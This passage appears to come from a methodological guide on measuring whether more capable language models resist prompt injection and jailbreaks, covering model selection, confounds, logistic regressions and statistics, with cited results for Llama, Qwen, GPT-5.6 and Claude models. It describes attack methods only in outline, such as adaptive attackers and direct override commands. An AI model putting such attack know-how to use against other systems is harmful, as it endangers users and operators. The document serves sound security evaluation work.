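Single-turn attacks can also be adaptive. Three of Panfilov and colleagues' four methods start a new conversation for every try, and in two of these the attacker revises its message after reading the earlier replies. Those two methods were more successful overall than the multi-turn method, which had 24 tries to their 25. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the multi-turn method looked stronger in its original study because a very capable model, GPT-4, wrote the attacks.

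The number of tries can also change which parts of an attack matter. In another experiment, Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed the model that scored its messages during the attack. A more capable scorer picked better messages, which raised the ASR when only the top-ranked message counted but made almost no difference when all 25 counted.

To isolate the effect of longer conversations, evaluators can run two tests, one in which the target still sees the earlier exchange and one in which it doesn't. Both can use the same attacker and harmful requests, and allow the same total number of replies from the target. The attacker should be able to revise its messages in both, so that nothing else differs.

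## Selecting the models

An evaluator can give every model the same harness, budget and attacks, but can't give commercial models the same training. The remaining option is to choose models whose differences in training don't correlate with capability. Some studies use only one model of each size. *RIPA* (2026), for example, tested prompt injections on five language models that control robots. A direct command to override earlier instructions worked every time on Llama 3.3 70B and never on the much smaller Llama 3 8B. *RIPA* cautions that, with one model per size class, size is confounded with family, safety training and host. The result shows that a large model can be vulnerable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size on security.

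### From a question to a list of models

The choice of models depends on the question. To find out whether buyers can use capability scores to shortlist products, the evaluator should sample the market, with as many providers as possible and each product in its usual configuration. To measure the effect of capability itself, the evaluator needs models that differ a lot in capability and as little as possible in everything else.

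The evaluator should choose the capability scale and the list of models before seeing any attack results. A different scale can give a different answer, and leaving models out afterwards can change a trend, as when Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models from their curve. One safeguard is to publish the plan in advance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) did this even for a reanalysis of existing data, registering its protocol, code and decision rule before examining any outcomes.

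A table with a row for each candidate model helps to find confounds. Its columns should cover provider, family, release date, open or closed weights, host, filters, context window and price. If any column largely predicts capability, the evaluator can't use that set of models to separate the factor's effect from that of capability. For example, if all the closed models are more capable than all the open ones, the evaluator needs to add a strong open model or a weak closed one.

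Overlap in capability between providers matters most. In the earlier example with six models, provider B's models were on average 20 capability points above provider A's, and the pooled line through all six sloped the wrong way. If provider B's models had capabilities of 40, 50 and 60, like provider A's, the pooled line would fall as steeply as the line within each provider. But the averages have to match closely. With provider B's models at 45, 55 and 65, the pooled line is almost flat, because they are so much easier to attack than provider A's models of equal capability. The analysis therefore still has to hold the provider fixed, even in a well-chosen set.

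The evaluator controls the harness, the reasoning setting and the budget, and can either fix each of these or vary it and test every model under each option. Fixing a setting requires fewer runs, but the result may hold only for the option chosen. It usually makes sense to vary the one or two settings most likely to change the result and fix the rest.

A pilot then shows whether the attacks can distinguish between the models. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested four models without added defences on the SEP benchmark. ASR was between 96% and 100% for every model, partly because they counted an attack as successful if any of six versions worked. Such a test reveals little about differences between the models. It is just as common for attacks to succeed too rarely. If none of 50 attacks succeed against a model, its true ASR could still be as high as about 6%.

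The evaluator can avoid both extremes by changing the strength of the attacks or the number of tries, as long as the change applies to every model. The pilot should use attacks that are not in the main test, so models outside the pilot don't gain an advantage.

Each model should also get a similar number of runs. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) compared 20 models from 10 families, but because of cost it ran seven of them 100 times each and five frontier models only 20 times each. An observed rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60% with 100 runs and 30% to 70% with 20. The results are therefore least precise for some of the models that matter most for identifying a trend.

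### Five designs

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ladder in one family | How ASR changes from a provider's smaller models to its larger ones | Capability and any hardening that differs by size |
| Successive checkpoints of one model | How each stage of training changes ASR | Capability and the safety content of each stage |
| Pairs of equally capable models from different providers | How much providers differ at a given capability | All the differences between the two providers |
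| Several ladders, crossed with harness and reasoning settings | Whether a trend holds across families and settings | Capability and anything else that changes along every ladder |
| Models trained for the purpose | The effect of size or training under a known recipe | Little, but the results may not apply to commercial models |

Pairs of models matched on capability are useful for checking how much other factors matter, but they can't measure the effect of capability, because it doesn't differ within a pair.

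### Ladders of open-weight models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compares models of increasing size within two families. The first is Pythia, a series of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. The second is Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and gave it no security training. They then added short computed strings to the texts to make the models misclassify them.

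The researchers counted an attack only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand, so errors the model made without an attack didn't affect the results. Even the smallest Pythia model classified about 98% of emails correctly. To keep attack success rates away from 0% and 100%, the researchers ran their main attack for ten rounds on three tasks and two rounds on three others, using the same number of rounds for every model size within a task.

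Larger Pythia models were often harder to attack. On film reviews, the median ASR was almost 100% against the smallest model and below 20% against the largest. On spam, however, ASR was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models had some advantage on two of the four tasks and no clear advantage on the others.

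By contrast, the larger chat versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had given safety training, withstood jailbreaks better than the smaller ones. The evaluation counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, which were about 56% of all requests for the smallest model and 98% for the largest. The smallest model was therefore tested only on the requests it refused most readily, so the real trend may be steeper. Howe and colleagues believe that larger models learn more from the same safety training. Alibaba may also have trained the larger models more thoroughly, and comparing finished models of different sizes can't rule that out.

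Later studies of ladders have not found a consistent direction either. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that Google's larger Gemma 3 models gave more unsafe responses, with rates of 6.2% for the 1B model, 8.6% for 4B, 15.6% for 12B and 14.5% for 27B. The largest model sometimes gave a disclaimer and then complied where the smallest refused. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), larger size also correlated with higher ASR for two of the more sophisticated attacks (0.44 and 0.50).

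*JailBound* (2026) reports that a middle size was the easiest to attack in each of three families, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma. The attempt and completion rates may have combined to produce this rise and fall, but chance could also easily produce it. If size made no difference in a ladder of five models, one of the three middle sizes would have the highest ASR 60% of the time. Either way, a ladder needs at least three models to show a peak.

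Settings can also change partway up a ladder. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 with 480 prompts. Among the sizes that got at least 90% of ordinary tasks right, ASR from prompt injection peaked at 47.0% for the 7B model and fell to 42.5% for the 14B model. But the 14B model ran in a compressed form to fit on the available graphics card. The compression could explain the fall, as could chance, since the fall is small.

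### Testing an assumption about three Llama models

To study whether better instruction-following makes models more vulnerable to prompt injection, Chen and colleagues compared three models without added defences: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, in rising order of capability. Llama 3.3 70B, the most capable, had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the comparison.

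Ideally, Chen and colleagues would have put models of different sizes through the same full post-training, but they couldn't afford this. They instead assumed that Meta had used similar training recipes and data for all three models. This is reasonable for the two Llama 3.1 models, which Meta released together, but doubtful for Llama 3.3. Two 70B models with the same training would be about equally capable, so the gain in capability from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B suggests that Meta changed the recipe or the data.

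Llama 3.3 70B's unexplained failures also make it a weak basis for a trend. Chen and colleagues found that it often failed at ordinary tool-using tasks because it made no usable tool call or repeated itself in a loop. After they trained it against injections, these failures became rarer, and its benign utility on AgentDojo, a benchmark for such tasks, rose from 59.8% to 84.5%. They could not explain the original failures because they did not know the details of Meta's training.

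Results for the later Llama 4 Scout, from another part of the paper, show how much can change between Meta's releases.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: MMLU-Pro | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| Capability: AlpacaEval2 (instruction-following) | 44.2% | 42.7% |
| ASR: InjecAgent (simulated tool calls) | 53.8% | 1.0% |
| ASR: AgentDojo | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| ASR: TaskTracker (instructions hidden in text) | 19.6% | 33.4% |

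Scout ranks above or below Llama 3.3 depending on the capability benchmark. Either way, the difference in capability is too small to plausibly explain a fall in ASR from 53.8% to 1.0%. Scout differs in both architecture and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training recipe, but it shows that capability is far from the only thing that changes between Llama releases.

Two Qwen models in the same paper fit the original finding better. ASR on TaskTracker was 13.9% for Qwen3 4B and 30.8% for the more capable Qwen3.6 27B. The gap was larger on AgentDojo, 3.4% against 26.7%, but benign utility also rose from 43.3% to 89.7%, so part of that gap is probably because the smaller model couldn't finish the attacker's task. The two models are from different generations, so this comparison has the same weakness as the Llama ladder.

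Adding benchmarks can't make up for testing only three models. If capability had no effect, the most capable of the three would still be the most vulnerable one time in three by chance. If that model happens to be unusually prone to following injected text, it will probably do so on several benchmarks.

### Checkpoints and matched pairs

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. Comparing checkpoints of one model keeps the provider, size and pretraining the same. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared three checkpoints of Tulu 3, whose developers published a checkpoint from each stage. The model was hardest to jailbreak after the initial stage, which trained it on example answers. Two later stages, which used preferences between answers and then rewards for verifiably correct ones, made it easier to jailbreak.

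If the later checkpoints are also more capable, the content of their training is a better explanation for their higher ASR than capability is, even though a graph would show ASR rising with capability. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* found that small models with preference training were usually less robust than those without it, and suggests that such training can weaken refusals when it focuses on helpfulness. To study capability, an evaluator would do better to take checkpoints from different points in pretraining and give each the same safety training.

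*Readable Before Actionable* includes a clear example of a matched pair. Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen2.5 models in the comparison were similarly accurate on ordinary tasks, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 27.1% for the Llama model and 47.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. The paper gives the training recipe and the way each model's software formats a conversation as possible reasons, but a single pair of models isn't enough to separate their effects.

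Matching on a noisy score also leaves a hidden difference. Suppose two models both score 60, but the average is 50 for one family and 70 for the other. If a model's score has a reliability of 0.8 within its family, the best estimates of the true scores are

50 + 0.8 × (60 − 50) = 58 and 70 + 0.8 × (60 − 70) = 62.

The model from the stronger family is probably still the more capable one. Using a longer benchmark, or several, reduces this error. Matching pairs at several levels of capability also helps, because the gap between two providers may be wide among their small models and narrow among their flagships.

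### Several ladders and models trained for the purpose

A stronger design compares models of different sizes within several families, because any one family may be unusual. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) studied models that sort documents by relevance, using several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 and more than one kind of attack. Larger models were generally easier to attack, but the trend was fairly steady for Gemma 3 and much less regular for Qwen3. In one test, the attack success rate was 75.3% for the 0.6B Qwen3 model and 3.3% for the 1.7B one. Testing either family alone would have given a misleading idea of how regular the relation between size and vulnerability is.

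Testing every model in each ladder under every combination of settings quickly increases the number of configurations. Three families of three models, with two harnesses and two reasoning settings, make 36. The evaluator could instead run all nine models in one standard configuration and only the smallest and largest of each family in the other three, for a total of 27. The extra configurations show whether a trend depends on the harness or on reasoning, but they add no models, so they don't help separate capability from other differences between the models. For example, if every provider hardens its flagship most, all the ladders will slope the same way regardless of the effect of capability.

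Training models for the purpose removes that problem, since the researchers decide how much security training each one gets. But they have to decide whether "the same training" means the same number of examples or the same amount of computation. Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked their classifiers and trained them on the attacks. To reach a given level of robustness, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation. The larger model is therefore likely to be more robust if both get the same number of examples, and the smaller one if both get the same amount of computation.

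Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B nearly the same defensive training, though with different learning rates. They then attacked both with an automated method that uses each model's internals.

| Model | ASR before training | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 47.1% |

The larger model remained much easier to attack, but in Nguyen and colleagues' agent tests, the larger of two Llama models with SecAlign training did slightly better. Models with the same security training can therefore rank differently under different attacks. The models also differed in more than size before this training, so the researchers controlled only the training they added.

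Chance in training also matters. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated the later training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with different random seeds, which determine the order of the data and other arbitrary details. The resulting models had different weaknesses. A researcher who trains one model of each size could mistake such a difference for an effect of size, so each size needs several seeds. This is practical for small models but not for models near the frontier, and nobody knows how well results from small models carry over.

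### How many models a correlation needs

A correlation *r* between capability and ASR across *n* independent models is statistically significant at the 5% level if its size reaches

*t* ÷ √(*t*² + *n* − 2),

where *t* is the critical value for *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. With 13 models *t* is 2.20, so the correlation has to reach about 0.55. The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues had 13 models and found −0.31.

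To calculate a confidence interval, we convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3).

For −0.31, *z* is −0.32 and the standard error is 0.32. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives −0.94 and 0.30, and converting back gives the interval quoted earlier, about −0.74 to 0.29.

The same scale shows how many models an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of that size:

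*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.32)² + 3 ≈ 80.

Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.7 takes about 14. With 13 models, the chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.31 is about 17%. A significant result would also overstate the size of that correlation, because with 13 models a correlation must be at least 0.55 in size to be significant.

A small set of models is adequate for some purposes. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared ways of measuring persuasion on 15 models and cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten when checking whether two benchmarks agree. With 15 models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. That is precise enough to tell strong agreement from none, which was the paper's aim, but not to detect a modest effect of capability.

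These calculations assume that the models are independent, and models from one family aren't. Suppose an evaluator wants the average ASR of models on the market and tests *n* models in families of *m*. If the ASRs of two models from the same family have a correlation of *ρ*, the set is worth only

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent models. For 12 models in three families of four, with a correlation of 0.7, this is 12 ÷ 3.1, or about 4. Twelve models in six families of two would be worth about 7. Adding more models to the same three families can never bring the total above 3 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3.

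Correlation between related models helps comparisons within families, because whatever two models share cancels out when we subtract one ASR from the other. With a correlation of 0.7, the variance of that difference is 30% of what it would be for two unrelated models. Since nobody could find 80 unrelated models of similar quality, an evaluator who wants to measure the effect of capability will usually learn more from several ladders than from one model per provider.

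### A set of 12 models and a cheaper set of 6

Suppose an evaluator in late 2026 wants to know whether capability itself makes agents harder to attack with indirect prompt injections. The following set would be a reasonable choice:

| Family | Models | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 5.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | Closed |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | Nano, Mini, GPT-5.4 | Closed |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 20B, 120B | Open |
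| Alibaba's Qwen3.5 | 4B, 9B, 27B | Open |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi | K3 | Open |

GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model, but it comes in three sizes, which makes it more useful here than a newer flagship on its own. The gpt-oss models allow a comparison of open and closed weights from one company. Kimi K3 is included to make openness less closely tied to low capability, not for within-family comparisons. In Dan and colleagues' coding tests, it did clearly better than Claude Haiku 5.5 in the same harness.

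Before the main test, the evaluator should run a pilot with at least one capability benchmark on all 12 models, using the same settings as the attacks, and check that the families' scores overlap. The pilot is especially important at the two ends of the range. Qwen3.5 4B may be unable to finish the attacker's tasks, and if so, a larger model should replace it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an ASR of only about 2% in Huang and colleagues' tests, so all three Claude models could have ASRs near zero. Allowing every model ten tries per goal would make differences among the Claude models easier to detect.

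All 12 models would run in one harness with the same token limit, both with reasoning on and with it off or as low as the model allows. With 300 attack runs per configuration, this takes 7,200 runs, and an ASR of 20% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. A fall in ASR at every step in all four ladders would be hard to put down to chance, because if every order within a family were equally likely, it would have only a 1 in 432 (6 × 6 × 6 × 2) chance of happening.

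A difference between larger and smaller models could still be due to hardening. Anthropic and OpenAI may protect their larger models better, and this set of models can't separate that from capability. Openness remains partly confounded with provider, because OpenAI is the only company in the set with both open and closed models. It is also confounded with release date in OpenAI's models, because gpt-oss is older than GPT-5.4. If the providers won't switch off their filters, the closed models also have protection that the open ones lack.

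A cheaper version keeps only the three GPT-5.4 models and the three Qwen3.5 models, with reasoning off or as low as possible. This takes 1,800 runs, half of them on models that the evaluator can run locally. Three pairs, each from a different family, would cover more providers, but two families of three can also show whether results peak at the middle model.

With six models, chance alone would make ASR fall at every step in both ladders once in 36 sets, or move in the same direction at every step, up or down, once in 18. Provider, openness, host and filters are now completely confounded. If ASR falls with size in one family and rises in the other, the evaluator can't tell which of these four factors is responsible. The difference could even come from capability, if all the Qwen models are weaker than the GPT ones and ASR peaks between them. The smaller set can help someone choose a size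 within one of these two families, but it can't support a claim about capable models in general.

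## Analysing and reporting results from many models

The 12-model design produces 7,200 attack runs, each of which either succeeds or fails. A regression on the individual runs can separate differences within model families from differences between them. Drawing a line through each model's average attack success rate (ASR) would mix the two, which is how the six-model example produced a slope in the wrong direction.

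### A regression for attack outcomes

Let *p* be the probability that an attack succeeds in a particular run. A logistic regression describes the logit of *p*, the logarithm of its odds, as a sum:

logit(*p*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (capability − family average) + *b*₂ × family average + *b*₃ × harness + *b*₄ × reasoning + *u* + *v*

The constant *b*₀ sets the general level. The coefficient *b*₁ is the within-family effect, which compares each model with the average capability of its own family, and *b*₂ is the between-family effect, which compares the families' averages. In the regression fitted to the six invented models, with each provider as a family, ten more points of capability within a family multiply the odds of a successful attack by about 0.79. Ten more points in the family average multiply them by about 1.57. As before, the within-family figure is the better guide to the effect of capability.

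Odds are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert the result back into percentages. Multiplying the odds by 0.79 lowers a 30% ASR to about 25%, but a 3% ASR only to about 2.4%.

The harness and reasoning terms are each coded as 0 or 1. Harness, for example, is 0 for runs in the shared harness and 1 for runs in the provider's own. The regression then assumes that changing the harness multiplies the odds by the same factor for every model. If that is doubtful, the evaluator can add an interaction between model and harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the size of this interaction next to the variation due to models and harnesses, along with the number of pairs of models whose order reverses. Reasoning may need an interaction too, because more reasoning effort improved results for only some of the four models in an analysis on the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* page.

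The last two terms are random effects. The regression gives every model its own *u*, which represents whatever makes that model easier or harder to attack than its capability, family, harness and reasoning setting predict. It also gives every attack its own *v*, because some attacks work on almost every model. It treats both as draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates each distribution's spread.

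### Many attempts on few models

Without *u*, the regression would treat 300 attacks on one model as 300 independent pieces of evidence about capability. Suppose 12 models, each attacked 300 times, have an average ASR of 20%. Their true ASRs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons unrelated to capability, and their capability scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points. Ignoring the differences between models would give a standard error of 0.7 points of ASR per 10 points of capability, when the correct figure is about 3.1. A chance slope of 3 points would then seem to be more than four standard errors from zero, when it is only about one. Running 3,000 attacks on each model instead of 300 would reduce the correct standard error only to 3.0.

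More attempts give a better comparison of two particular models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) addresses this kind of comparison by treating the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error then shows how much a model's score might change with a different sample. This is the right approach for asking whether Opus resists attacks better than Sonnet. For a claim about capable models in general, the models tested are also a sample, usually a small one.

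Attacks can also be related, since the same injected text may appear in several scenarios, or an attacker may submit dozens of versions of one idea. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the fact that questions in the same group tend to have similar results. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and almost twice the ordinary one on a mathematics test with each question translated into several languages.

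Repeating each attack reduces noise, but adding new attacks usually reduces it more. In Miller's example, where the chance of success on each question is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, running every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, while using twice as many questions halves it. Miller also advises against trying to get steadier results by lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, because this changes the behaviour under test. In one of his examples, it triples the variation between questions.

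### HiBayES and related methods

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) object in *HiBayES* that methods like Miller's need roughly 20 to 30 results per group, while a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. They propose hierarchical Bayesian regressions similar to the one above. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a stated range of plausible values, and updates it with the data.

The main benefit for small samples is partial pooling, which moves an uncertain estimate towards the average of its group. The weight on a model's own result is approximately

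variance of true ASRs between models ÷ (variance of true ASRs between models + sampling variance of this model's ASR).

Suppose the group's average ASR is 30%, true ASRs have a standard deviation of 10 points, and attacks on one model succeed in 10 of 20 runs. The model's own result gets a weight of 100 ÷ (100 + 125), or 0.44, so its estimated ASR is about 39% instead of 50%. If attacks had succeeded in 50 of 100 runs, the estimate would be 46%.

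Partial pooling can also hide a real exception, such as a new model with an unusual weakness. If the regression includes capability, it pulls the estimate for a model with few tests towards the attack success rate predicted from that model's capability. Plotting these adjusted estimates against capability would exaggerate the trend, so a plot should show the raw rates.

Luettgau and colleagues also show how unequal numbers of tests can distort an average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average across all questions is 78% because most of them are about reasoning, whereas the paper's regression puts overall performance halfway between the two areas. An evaluator with 900 email attacks and 100 browser attacks must also choose how to weight the two groups, and should report their rates separately before combining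 them.

Their rule for comparing two models is less convincing. They count the models as different if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. But an interval can be wide just because there are few runs. If attacks succeed in 3 of 10 runs on one model and 200 of 1,000 on another, the second interval lies well inside the first, yet the first model's true attack success rate could be three times the second's. Two intervals can also overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference between the two success rates.

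*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the variation in scores in more detail, using seven open-weight models and 63 languages. On language-understanding tests, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance. On reasoning tests, 46.3% came from the interaction between model and benchmark, so how the models compared depended heavily on the benchmark. The paper also measures how much adding facts about each language to the regression reduced the unexplained variation between languages.

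An evaluator can do the same with capability. If the standard deviation of *u* falls from 0.8 to 0.6 when capability is added to the regression, capability accounts for 1 − 0.36 ÷ 0.64, or 44%, of the variance between models. That percentage will be much less certain than Uppadhyay and colleagues' figures, because a security study usually has only about a dozen models, whereas they had dozens of languages.

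Item response theory, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, is closely related. Removing capability, harness and reasoning from the regression leaves the simplest item response model, which has only the constant, *u* (a model's vulnerability) and *v* (an attack's effectiveness). This model can compare models that faced different attacks, but it assumes that an attack which is stronger against one model is stronger against all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results in TRAP don't fit that assumption, because attacks using buttons succeeded against it far more often than attacks using links. Giving each model a separate *u* for each type of attack would show such a weakness.

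The statistical model can also include a term for the judge. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework for assessing an automated judge's reliability while also answering the main research question.

### Three or four families

With so few families, the regression can't reliably estimate how much the effect of capability varies between families. A Bayesian analysis will still give an estimate, but it will depend heavily on the prior. It is more informative to replace the family average in the regression with a separate constant for each family, and to show each family's slope in its own panel.

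In Bazinska and colleagues' b3 results, for example, the vulnerability score with reasoning on changed by −0.10 from the smallest to the largest GPT-5 model, −0.17 for Gemini 2.5, −0.01 for gpt-oss and +0.06 for Claude 4. We can average the change across all four families, then recalculate the average leaving out one family at a time.

| Family left out | Average change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
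| None | −0.055 |
| GPT-5 | −0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −0.017 |
| gpt-oss | −0.070 |
| Claude 4 | −0.093 |

The average stays negative whichever family is left out, but without Gemini it is close to zero. The 95% confidence interval for the average across all four families is about −0.22 to 0.11. With only four observations, one per family, the interval extends 3.2 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 2. Even this interval is optimistic, because OpenAI trained two of the families, so the observations may not be independent.

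A single line through all the models would hide these differences. It is useful only for predicting the ASR of an untested model, and the evaluator should check how well it does that. The evaluator can fit the line without one provider's models, predict their ASRs, and repeat this for every provider. If the typical error is 15 percentage points, a buyer will learn little from the line, even if its *p*-value is very small.

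### Missing results and uncertain rankings

Large collections of results often have gaps. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* page has a table of results for 29 "subjects" on 1,081 AgentDojo test items, most of which combine a user's task with an injected one. About 74% of the cells contain a result. The page ranks the subjects by average accuracy, which is not the same as attack success rate (ASR).

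Missing runs can distort a ranking of models by attack success rate (ASR). Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, each with an ASR of 40% on 500 strong attacks and 10% on 500 weak ones. The first is tested on all 1,000 attacks and has an overall ASR of 25%. The second is tested on all the weak attacks but only half the strong ones, so its overall ASR is 20%, and the 5-point difference comes entirely from the missing runs.

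The simplest solution is to compare two models only on the items that both attempted. If each has results for 74% of AgentDojo's items, they share between 519 and about 800 items. The regression can use the remaining results too, because *v* adjusts for how strong each attack is. However, the regression can't correct for runs that are missing because of how they would have ended. If an agent crashes most often while following an injection, dropping the crashed runs makes it look safer than it is.

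Using the same attacks also makes the comparison more precise. Miller's formula for the standard error of a difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results across attacks. Suppose 600 attacks succeed 20% of the time on one model and 16% on the other. If we treat the results as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it runs from 0.9 to 7.1, which excludes zero.

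The 29 subjects include only 22 distinct model versions, because some versions appear more than once. One version of GPT-4o appears five times, once by itself and four times with a different defence each time. Its accuracy ranges from 0.17 to 0.51, almost the full range of the table (0.16 to 0.51). Correlating capability with all 29 scores would count this version five times and treat the effect of its defences as noise.

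The repeated rows are useful for comparing defences. Repeating the user's request after the tool output raised accuracy for GPT-4o (from 0.445 to 0.509) and Claude 3 Sonnet (from 0.32 to 0.40) but lowered it for Llama 3.3 70B (from 0.307 to 0.266). A single coefficient for this defence would hide that these effects differ in direction.

Small score differences in a ranking rarely mean much. First and second place in the table differ by 0.001, which is about one item. To show how uncertain a ranking is, an evaluator can resample the attack groups at random with replacement, rank the models again, repeat this a thousand times, and report the range of places each model took, such as "second to sixth". If the evaluator instead tests all 66 pairs of 12 models for significance at the 5% level, about three pairs would differ significantly by chance even if all 12 models were equally secure.

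### Three successes in ten against six in ten

Tests of hacking skill often have very few runs. On one of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack, a checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs and a newer checkpoint in 6 of 10. The success rate doubled, but with only 10 runs each, it is unclear whether the newer checkpoint is better.

Fisher's exact test suits samples this small. With the total fixed at nine successes in 20 runs, it gives the probability that chance would divide the successes at least this unevenly between the checkpoints. Of the 184,756 ways to assign ten of the runs to the first checkpoint, 34,166 give it three successes or fewer, and another 34,166 give it six or more. The *p*-value is therefore 68,332 ÷ 184,756, or about 0.37.

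This doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +60 percentage points, so the newer checkpoint could be slightly worse or much better. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take nearly 50 runs of each checkpoint.

A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint is better. This probability and the *p*-value of 0.37 come from the same 20 runs but measure different things, so the 90% is not stronger evidence, although it sounds more encouraging. It also doesn't show how much better the newer checkpoint is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package called evalstats, acknowledges the appeal of Bayesian methods for small samples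 but uses conventional ones. It recommends no interval for comparing two separate sets of runs like these.

### The prompt injection results for Claude Opus 5

In July 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compared Claude models with competitors on a new prompt injection benchmark. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition behind it, built the benchmark with AISI, CAISI and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. These are some of the results:

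| Model | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison and sells three of the models in it. It tested Claude without additional safeguards, but tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. If those safeguards blocked any attacks, Claude's true lead is larger than the table shows. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures without this information.

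The three GPT-5.6 models come from one company and one release. OpenAI describes Sol as its flagship, Terra as a capable, cheaper model and Luna as the fastest and most economical, so by that ranking the attack success rate (ASR) falls as capability rises. But the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions new classifiers for sensitive topics only on Sol and Terra. If these classifiers blocked some of the injected actions, they would make Luna look worse by comparison.

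Other tests of the same three models produced different rankings. OpenAI measured robustness to known attacks in search results and function calls, where a higher score is better. It later added tests with GPT-Red, a model it trained to write attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the ASRs for GPT-Red's indirect injections.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
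|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run, ASR within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
| OpenAI's known attacks, robustness score | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| OpenAI's GPT-Red, ASR per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |

Sol is the hardest of the three models to attack in Anthropic's test and the easiest in OpenAI's test with GPT-Red. Differences in the attacks probably explain part of this reversal. Anthropic used a fixed set of attacks that had worked on several other models, while GPT-Red searches for new ones. GPT-Red is also a strong attacker. OpenAI found that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6's defences, which may have helped the three models to different degrees. The differences between the models in the GPT-Red test are also small enough that they could be due to chance.

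The security ranking of the Claude models depends on the attacks too. Anthropic also used an adaptive attacker called Shade in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. With reasoning on and safeguards off, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 scenarios and against Sonnet 5 in 7. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that Opus 5 is always more secure than Sonnet 5.

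The number of scenarios limits the precision of Anthropic's comparison more than the number of attacks does. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, but the observed rate was 20%. The successes must therefore be concentrated in some of the scenarios. In the most extreme case, 15 attempts would always succeed in some scenarios and never in the rest. If the published rates are averages over the 28 scenarios, the standard error in that case would be 7.6 points for Sol and 8.7 for Terra, so the 10-point gap between them could easily be chance. The 18-point gap between Opus 5 and Sol would still be more than two standard errors.

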